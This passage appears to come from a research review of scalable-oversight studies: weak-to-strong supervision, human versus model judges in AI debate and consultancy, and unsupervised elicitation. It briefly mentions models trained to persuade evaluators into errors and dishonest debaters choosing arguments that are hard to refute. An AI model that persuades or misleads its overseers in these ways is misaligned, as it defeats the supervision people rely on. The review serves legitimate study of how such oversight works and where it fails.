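| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 51 | 68–77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, short reasoning | 25 | 68–77 |

The classifiers most easily distinguished people from the model versions that did worse than them, and were not reliably better than chance for the two that did better. This is a problem for using small models as stand-ins for humans, because experimenters make a supervisor weak by choosing a less capable model, and here less capability made the errors less human. However, neither model is small by the standards of weak-to-strong experiments, and the weaker versions are one large model with less time to reason. The classifiers also covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model version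 made mistakes, and only the errors that the method could reconstruct.

People and models also differed in which puzzles they failed most often. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model versions. Three of the four versions are the same model, which probably accounts for some of the agreement between versions. Even so, these figures are the clearest available sign that models have difficulties in common that people don't share.

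### The wrong answers that students choose

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the wrong answers of language models and students on 3,202 four-option questions from school and university subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. When a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three wrong options. That model is about the size of the supervisors in the EleutherAI and Anthropic experiments. A version with 72 billion parameters reached 59.3%, but it was wrong on only 435 questions, compared with 1,781 for the small one.

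So even a very small model tends to repeat some popular misconceptions. It is harder to judge how humanlike this is, because the study doesn't give the same figure for individual students. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their measure, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who get the question wrong pick the most common wrong answer. If wrong answers to the real questions are spread similarly, 51.6% could be close to human behaviour.

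The result also depends on how the question is presented. The 51.6% comes from showing the model all four options and asking it to choose a letter. When the researchers instead measured how likely the model was to produce each option's text without seeing the others, the figure fell to 39.0%. OpenAI's language tasks also presented one option at a time, so the resemblance to human errors may have been weaker there too, although finetuning could have changed it.

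Outside the classroom, too, people and models make related kinds of errors on different questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem changed the accuracy of both people and models. People's errors were also fairly consistent when problems were repeated, so inattention and guessing could not fully explain them. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a grammar test in four languages. Models mostly mirrored human error patterns, but people did worst in English and the models did worst in Catalan.

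Some questions that are easy for people can be hard for a capable model. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question about a portable camping light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Among human players, 67% correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". The mismatch also appears in marking, which is closer to a supervisor's job. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which analyses how well models mark short written answers, found that models were not reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagreed.

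Changing a model's size does not reliably make it match people better. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites work by He-Yueya and colleagues in which smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones, whereas Liu and colleagues found that larger models matched slightly better. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at estimating how hard questions would be for students, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.44. The stronger models agreed with each other more than with the student data, and the weaker ones were more erratic. If small supervisors also make erratic mistakes, these should be easier for student models to ignore than mistakes that many people share.

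### Which human errors does a small model reproduce?

Ignorance is the easiest source of human error to reproduce. An experimenter can choose a supervisor that answers 60% or 80% of the questions correctly, to match the people it stands in for. But models and people have different gaps in their knowledge, so a model with the same error rate will still get different questions wrong.

Human fatigue has no real counterpart in small models. *REALM* (2026) notes that human labellers differ in expertise, familiarity with the task and attention. One person's attention also varies over a working day, whereas a trained model with fixed settings is no more prone to error on its ten-thousandth example than on its first. Researchers can imitate slips by changing labels at random, but students remove random errors easily. Tiredness could do more damage if it leads people to use a shortcut, such as always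 preferring the longer response, because students learn errors of that kind quickly. The comparison on grid puzzles provides little evidence about fatigue because LeGris and colleagues filtered out answers that looked like slips in execution.

Shared bias matters more, because developers usually combine several people's labels by majority vote, which keeps any mistake that most labellers make. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that small models make some of the same mistakes, presumably learned from human writing. In the standard weak-to-strong design, the supervisor first trains on correct labels, which should correct some of its initial misconceptions. But in preference data the "correct" labels are people's own choices, so a supervisor that trains on them also learns the biases they contain.

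The three-run experiment leaves out errors caused by persuasion, because the supervisor never reads anything the student wrote to win its approval. Human supervisors would have to read such material, and in a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF had trained the models to convince them.

### Human labels and model labels for the same student

Differences between human and model errors matter for the proxy only if they change what the student learns. The most direct test is to train two copies of one student on the same examples, one with human labels and the other with a small model's labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, did this with Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chat responses. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of the human-labeled data and had it label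 the rest. They then trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on either the human labels or OPT-125M's labels.

A separate reward model scored responses from students trained on the small model's labels about as high as responses from those trained on human labels, and sometimes higher. GPT-4 compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts each and chose each version about equally often. Yet the two sets of labels matched on only 60.6% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

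Tao and Li conclude that human labels are themselves unreliable. Where the small model and the human labellers disagreed, the reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time. Most of these disagreements seem to have been close calls. When the researchers asked GPT-4 ten times which response was better, its more common answer made up 66% of its answers on the disputed examples and 84% on the others.

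But the students' scores may depend little on the labels. The same student scored nearly the same with supervisors ranging from OPT-125M to GPT-4. Even a student trained only on examples where the small model disagreed with the human labellers gained 1.79 points of reward, compared with 2.61 for the full set. One likely reason is that training includes finetuning on the chosen responses, and even the worse of two chat responses teaches a base model to answer like an assistant. If almost any labels produce a similar score, equal scores are weak evidence that the small model makes the same mistakes as humans.

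In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found that students trained on only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about did better than students trained on human labels for every example. Without this selection, the small model's labels beat human labels on harmlessness but not on helpfulness. They report single training runs, so small differences could be due to chance. The selected examples may also have been better training material regardless of who labelled them, as with the easy chess puzzles of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. Training another student on human labels for the same 30% would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the selection.

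In both studies, the small model had learned from the same kind of human labels it later replaced. The results therefore show that a small model can extend a limited supply of human preferences, which is useful for reducing costs, but not that a small model that learned a factual task from correct answers makes the mistakes a person would make.

### Schoolchildren as supervisors

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that Burns and colleagues suggested, with third-graders supervising the strongest available models. To be informative, it would need a small model as accurate as the children on the same questions, so that only the kind of error differs. A third set of labels, with the same number of errors placed at random, would show how much any pattern in the mistakes matters. If strong models trained on the children's labels did clearly worse than those trained on the small model's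 labels, the usual experiments with small models as supervisors would be too optimistic.

Researchers could run a cheaper version of this experiment with existing data. The dataset of Liu and colleagues records the share of students who chose each option, so researchers could draw one answer per question in those proportions and train a strong model on the results. About 60% of the labels would be right, and students' most common mistakes would appear most often. But the labels would be less consistent than one person's answers. A single person may apply the same misconception to every question on a topic, which would give the strong model a clearer pattern to copy.

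## Do weaker models judge arguments as humans do?

In some other oversight experiments, the supervisor reads arguments from a more capable model and then decides what is true. A small model is a good stand-in for a person in this role only if the same arguments shift both their judgments in the same direction.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two strong models, usually copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. It assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it once the opposing model points it out. Developers could use the judge's verdicts to train systems that know more than their supervisors.

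The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one strong model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question the consultant. In most experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

Researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker model because people are slow and expensive. In a paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people, which produced 507 judgements, and more than 40 with models, which produced over 75,000.

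Two 2024 studies set the expectations for this work. Khan and colleagues let the debaters quote from a story the judge could not see, and both human and model judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was hardly better than asking the judge the question directly. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The models in both studies are now far out of date, but the results suggested that debate helps mainly by giving the judge facts it lacks.

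### The same debates for people and models

Carro and colleagues asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement, with no hidden text to learn about. They used ten pairs of statements on each of ten topics. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or consultancy session, and chose again.

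Of the 92 people who judged a debate this way, 41.3% were right before reading it and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = .028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the debate judges.

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Right and wrong answers would have changed equally often if people had simply guessed again, so this is fairly good evidence that debate changed people's minds for the better. In the consultancy group the two rates were nearly equal (16 of 39 and 18 of 41), as one would expect if people followed the consultant whether or not it was right. The debate group started about ten points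 lower than the consultancy group, so part of its improvement could still have been a return to normal after an unlucky start. The groups' final scores are less conclusive, because a nine-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

Two features of the task may have made these debates unusually easy to judge. The researchers required every debater to argue from a general position on the topic. The debater defending the false statement about supersonic flights had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, while its opponent could point to Concorde. A dishonest system that could choose its own argument would probably pick one that was harder to refute. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

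Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. Their accuracy of 58.4% was about the same as the main debate group's, but not reliably better than guessing.

The model judges read the same debates. The table covers five commercial models that were not told what to believe. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

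| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 2 of 168 (1.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 11 of 180 (6.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 11 of 171 (6.4%) |
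| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline of more than six points is just short of significance (p = .068). In consultancy, which the researchers tested only with this model, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

### How much do the starting scores explain?

The paper's title claims that humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. The contrast looks much smaller in the last two columns of the table. Four of the five models corrected their wrong answers about as often as people did, or more often. Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often, but it gave up right answers at the same rate as people, 10.5%.

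Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy fell because it started with many more right answers to lose than the human judges did. At the human rates, a judge would keep 89.5% of its right answers and correct 35.2% of its wrong ones. If it started at 85% accuracy, it would end at about 81%, four points lower. A judge who started at 41% and changed answers at Claude Sonnet 4's rates would end at about 47%, six points higher.

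This calculation uses fixed rates, but the real rates probably vary. People who know little about a topic get some answers right by luck, and they should give up a lucky guess more readily than an answer they know. The few questions that a well-informed model gets wrong may also be the hardest to correct. Still, the calculation shows that the change in accuracy alone cannot establish that people judge debates better than models do. Claude Sonnet 4 is still a poor judge by this standard, because it gave up answers it mostly had good reason to keep.

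The starting scores also show that these "weaker" models were not weaker than the people they replaced. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the debaters and the commercial judges may have been too narrow. The gap would be wide for a person supervising a superhuman system, so these model judges imitate that situation poorly.

### Beliefs held and beliefs assigned

To give models more room to improve, the researchers also tried to make them start with wrong beliefs. For the human groups, they selected participants instead. Participants first said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, and a script then randomly removed some people from any overrepresented side. The debate group was nearly balanced (47 people with the right belief, 45 with the wrong one), but the consultancy group was less so (48 and 32). Removing people this way affects a group's starting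 score, but it cannot make anyone change an answer after reading a debate.

The prompt gave each model a general belief and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". Before the verdict, the prompt told the model to rely only on this belief and the debate, not its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its judgement if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows the judges whose general belief was wrong.

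| Judges with a wrong general belief | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.2 improved the most when it had no assigned belief, but with a wrong one it ended further from the truth than any other model here. With a correct belief it rose from 86.4% to 99.5%. The simplest explanation is that it followed the instruction to argue from a given point of view, and the debate gave it material to do so. By contrast, a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed has no hidden knowledge to set aside and no instruction to stay in character.

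Assigned beliefs also influenced the models more than real beliefs influenced people. Before the debate, models chose the specific statement that matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Carro and colleagues accept that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, in which case part of the result reflects how models follow instructions. This half of the study is therefore weak evidence about how a mistaken human supervisor would respond to a debate.

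### Small judges and the order of arguments

Most weak-to-strong experiments use supervisors much smaller than GPT-5.2. Three of Carro and colleagues' judges were closer to the usual size: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). When they were not assigned beliefs, all three did worse after the debate. Gemma's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Qwen's from 68.2% to 58.6% and Llama's from 74.4% to 62.8%, although only Gemma's decline is clearly larger than chance would explain.

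All three started well above the human judges, so even a 4-billion-parameter model had more knowledge of these topics than the people did. They were much worse at judging debates, partly because they responded to the order of the arguments. The researchers presented every debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when that argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. A judge that always chose the first argument would score 100% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable order effect when the researchers checked it with assigned beliefs.

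Position bias depends on the debate format as well as the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker can answer the first within the same round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker when judging such debates on moral questions. Averaging the model's judgements over both speaking orders removes the advantage to either side, but it doesn't recover the judgement the model would have made without the bias.

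The researchers also tried to give the small models beliefs by altering their internal activations to push them towards characters such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. With every method, the models still lost an average of 8 to 11 points after the debate. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93 out of 100, even where most of its answers were wrong. People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Among those who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. Replacing people with a judge like Gemma could therefore change the result of a training method that weights labels by the judge's confidence, even if the two were equally accurate.

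### Several judges at once

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups would do better than single judges. For the human judges, they formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, each made up of participants who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. With both methods, accuracy rose by just over 19 points after the debate, and both increases were statistically significant.

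The individuals in these groups improved by only 13 points. The rest of the groups' improvement came from majority voting, which moves a group's accuracy further from 50% than that of its members. If three independent judges are each right 45.5% of the time, their majority is right 43.3% of the time, but if each is right 58.5% of the time, the majority is right 62.6% of the time. Voting can therefore increase the benefit of a debate that moves typical judges from just below 50% to just above it, but it would make a group worse if most of its members stayed wrong.

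In a separate experiment, people read the debate and then discussed the question in small chat groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and hardly changed during the discussion (62.2%), but their confidence rose by another five points. In mixed groups, one person talked to two models that defended opposite statements. The humans' accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither gain was statistically significant.

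Groups of three identical models, all Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, gained little from any procedure. Majority voting raised their accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, and confidence-weighted voting raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%. When the models had to discuss the debate and agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it. When two of the three judges had the correct belief, the group was right 92.6% of the time before this discussion but 81.9% after it, so the mistaken judge or the pressure to agree sometimes overturned a correct verdict.

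Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical models. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied personal profiles, such as different religions and political views, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the profiles made the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

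The failure of identical judges matters for any experiment that replaces a group of people with copies of one small model. The copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less able to outvote them than people who err independently.

### Equal accuracy on COVID-19 claims

An earlier comparison of human and model judges was more favourable to the models. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views to judge, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with access to scientific sources that the judges did not see. The judges could question it between rounds.

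Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both belief groups. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published figures imply that people ended up agreeing with the consultant more often when it defended the right answer (84% of sessions) than when it defended the wrong one (63%). But a wrong consultant still persuaded about half of the people who had started with the right answer.

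After debate, the model judges were as accurate as the human judges. GPT-4o was correct 69.8% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was correct 70.7% of the time. Both models were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a difference of 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5.

Their individual verdicts were less alike. Model judges without a persona agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of the debates. Rahman and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from coin tosses, but judges this accurate would agree on 58% by chance, so the similarity measure from the previous section is only about 0.24. A student trained on the models' verdicts would see quite different errors from one trained on people's verdicts, even though the error rate is the same. This is less worrying if two people also often disagree about the same debate, since the proper standard for a stand-in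 would be how often people agree with each other.

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas based on their participants, including their age, politics and opinions about COVID-19. Its accuracy after debate rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, both higher than the accuracy of the people the personas described. Its agreement with human judges fell to 66.1% and, once corrected for the higher accuracy, the similarity was about half its previous value. In debate, the personas therefore made GPT-4o more useful for accurate oversight but less useful for predicting how people would perform.

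### Checking an objection or repeating it

Neither comparison shows how a good judge uses an argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using only models as judges. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. The judge sees the problem and decides whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic, another copy of the strong model, may agree or disagree with the solution. In this study's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer and is never assigned a wrong one.

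The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also examined how often judges that gave a right verdict had worked through the solution themselves instead of summarising what the other models had written.

| Debater → judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution, consultancy (%) | Judge checked the solution, debate (%) |
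|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The critic helped judges that kept checking solutions themselves. The two judges that did not benefit checked less when given a critique, and often reported its objection rather than evaluating it. In these two pairs, the critic was also no better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was alone, so even a careful judge had little to gain from it. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, the experiment can't separate their effects or rule out overall ability as a simpler explanation. The Qwen judge's 14-point gain also shrank to 7.3 points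 with a simpler prompt.

Judges did not need to be able to solve a problem themselves to benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic problems by itself but benefited greatly from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not benefit. A small model chosen because it solves as many problems as people do might therefore still respond to criticism quite differently from them.

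In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, almost all of the gain from debate came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. The study had no human judges, so it remains unclear whether people would check the critic's objection or accept it without checking. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results suggest that people do some of both.

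### The same ranking, different scores

When a debate has a known right answer, the judge's verdict is either right or wrong. But a supervisor may have to rate the quality of an argument, and that rating can only be checked against other people's opinions. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 speeches by expert human debaters and several older automatic systems. Each speech argued one side of a controversial question, and fifteen people had rated it from 1 to 5.

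Some models, including Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. By this test, they could replace a member of the panel. Larger models also ranked the speeches much as the average rater did, but models with fewer than 7 billion parameters consistently did worse.

The stronger models gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5 72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by the old language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. This difference would hardly affect a training method that uses only which of two speeches is judged better, but a method that accepts every speech with a score of at least 3 would discard many that people would have accepted.

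Sternlicht and colleagues also had the best model judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all the judges preferred these to the speeches by human experts. The researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches. The models' agreement with people on older speeches is some reason to trust this preference, but the older machine-written speeches were mostly poor, and a model that rates those well might still overrate fluent modern ones.

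### Why the studies disagree

Two models served as judges in both comparisons with people, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the judge from that of the study design. GPT-4o was right 84.9% of the time after Carro and colleagues' debates and 69.8% after those of Rahman and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.6% in the first study and 70.7% in the second. The choice of questions and debaters can therefore change whether a model appears much better than people or no better, and whether a small model appears to succeed or fail as a judge.

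The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Carro and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after a debate. Rahman and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy in their main results for models. A debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's first answer, because an assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time and can make the judge less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, lost accuracy with both methods but slightly less with debate.

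The debaters' access to information is another likely cause. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite research that the judge had not seen, as in the older experiments with hidden stories, so even a well-informed judge could learn something new from a debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, the commercial models' training had probably already covered most of the relevant facts, so the debate could mainly unsettle their answers. People knew much less, so the same debate gave them new facts. This would explain why debate helped human judges in both studies but model judges less consistently, even if people are no better at weighing arguments.

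Human and model judges agree more closely on which method is best than on how much it helps. In both studies, people did better after debate than after consultancy. So did nearly every model tested with both, though Claude Sonnet 4's advantage was too small to be reliable. For both people and groups of identical models, confidence-weighted voting worked best, followed by simple voting and then discussion, although the differences were small for people. Tests on model judges could therefore have helped researchers choose which methods to try on people, but not predict how much those methods would help. A researcher who had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma might have dropped it, even though it helped people.

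## How do the test students differ from superhuman models?

The student in these experiments is an imperfect stand-in for a superhuman system. It is usually a base model finetuned to answer questions that people can already answer. A superhuman system would probably know things that nobody has written down. It would also have had much more training after pretraining, including practice at long tasks, and its aims might conflict with those of its supervisors.

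### What the student has already read

Burns and colleagues think that their students' pretraining data included many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, for example as questions on online forums or in slightly different wording. They consider it highly likely that the GPT-4 models were pretrained on science questions like those in SciQ. This pretraining leakage makes supervision easier, because a student pretrained on thousands of answered science questions has already learned to recognize right answers.

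A superhuman model may acquire its most valuable knowledge differently from the test students. It could learn by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, to predict which designs will fail without ever reading a person's explanation. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent and suspect they are harder to elicit than abilities the model has seen people use. If so, today's PGR values are too high as estimates for superhuman models.

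In the few-shot prompting experiments, the largest students often did about as well when shown five solved examples before a new question as they did after finetuning. Most smaller models did poorly with five examples or none. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so a good score means that the model already had the ability and could easily use it.

The researchers then put the weak supervisor's answers in the prompt instead of the correct ones. This lowered the students' scores, though scores were higher with more capable supervisors. Small students did poorly compared with finetuning on weak labels, but the largest did about as well or better. For them, only finetuning with the confidence loss generally still gave better results than prompting. Five weak labels could therefore work as well for the largest students as a whole training set of them, as one would expect if the labels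 mainly identify the task.

Burns and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. Prompting has the model continue a text as its pretraining data would, whereas finetuning can reward any knowledge that leads to the right label, wherever it came from. If they are right, prompting experiments are even weaker evidence about superhuman students than finetuning experiments are.

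### Students that had never seen a label

To test students without this kind of leakage, the OpenAI group used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet images. They tested the classifiers on another 10,000.

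| Student | AlexNet's accuracy (%) | Student with AlexNet's labels (%) | Student with correct labels (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

Both students clearly outperformed their supervisor, so a student can do this without having seen human answers to the task. The more capable student gained more accuracy (7.6 points versus 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of the gap because its ceiling was much higher.

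The experiment doesn't show that superhuman knowledge would be as easy to reach. People invented ImageNet's categories for things they can see. A model that represents similar photographs in similar ways has already largely grouped them by category, so the labels only have to name the groups. The safety of a complicated program may not correspond to any such natural grouping. Training only a linear classifier also limits how well a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes, so this design avoids part of the imitation problem.

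### When the student does as well alone

If the labels only identify the task, a student might not need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method they call Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The model labels a set of examples itself and then trains on those labels. ICM searches for labels with a high score on this formula:

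Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. Two different answers to the same maths problem, for instance, contradict each other if both are labelled "true". Without the contradiction term, the search could end with the same label on every example, which is very predictable but useless. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

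The search goes like this:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the existing labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved. Sometimes keep it even if the score has fallen, but do so less often as the search goes on.
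5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, returning to earlier labels as well, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels. The tasks were checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the better of two chat responses (Alpaca), and telling which of two blog posts a man had written.

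| Task | Correct labels (%) | The model's own labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person's label per example) | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

On the three tasks with correct labels, the models scored about one point lower with their own labels than with the correct ones. On Alpaca, they scored higher with their own labels than with individual human labellers' labels, judged against the majority view of four people.

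These results make PGR harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 78%, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is then 0.9. If the same student reaches 79% with labels it produced itself, the supervisor contributed nothing useful. PGR would then measure how easily the student's ability can be elicited by almost any method, and would be a poor measure of the quality of the supervision.

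Comparing the student with its own untrained score, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. Wen and colleagues' untrained models were often no better than guessing, even with a carefully designed prompt, yet they could come close to the ceiling without anyone else's labels. Experimenters could measure what a supervisor adds by including a fourth training run, in which the student learns from its own labels.

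Errors in the labels did affect the models. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own labels, and put them in a long prompt, the results were clearly worse. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that students easily ignore random errors. The findings may differ because a prompt holds few examples (160 for Alpaca), so random errors have less chance to cancel out than in a large training set.

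ICM still needs people to choose the examples, describe the task and state which answers contradict each other, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the full training process as semi-supervised. The paper also offers an explanation for the good results. A language model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which generalise badly. Preferring behaviour that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model rules out many of the bad ones, because the pretrained model is the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. But that approximation comes largely from human writing, and it may be much worse on subjects people have written nothing useful about.

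### Can researchers test superhuman knowledge?

The blog task is a partial answer to the objection about leakage, because the models were much better at it than people. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators, who were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, while the model trained on its own labels reached about 80%. Researchers could score the task without anyone being able to infer gender from the text, because the bloggers had stated it themselves. Similar tests could use other facts that people record but cannot easily infer.

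The comparison with human supervision is less convincing. The annotators labelled only 48 training examples, with an accuracy of 53.8%, so their labels contained almost no information. Unsurprisingly, a prompt with these labels failed to bring out the model's full ability. The blogs come from a widely used public dataset, and Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining text to check for it. They point out that the data for another of their experiments, on a commercial assistant, was certainly not in the base model's pretraining text.

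ICM also has a clear limit. Its developers built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because the model could not know about this preference. Even a poor supervisor who liked poems about the sun would have given the student information it lacked. Such tasks would test supervision better than questions whose intended answers the student can guess from the wording.

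Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make these methods look too good, because truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, and others used correct labels from a much easier task.

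| What was changed | Example | What a good method should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than truth stands out | One of two maths solutions has extra punctuation, or a character in the prompt agrees with it | Choose the correct solution anyway |
| One kind of example dominates | 99% or all of the training examples are harmless computer commands | Still rank harmless commands above malicious ones |
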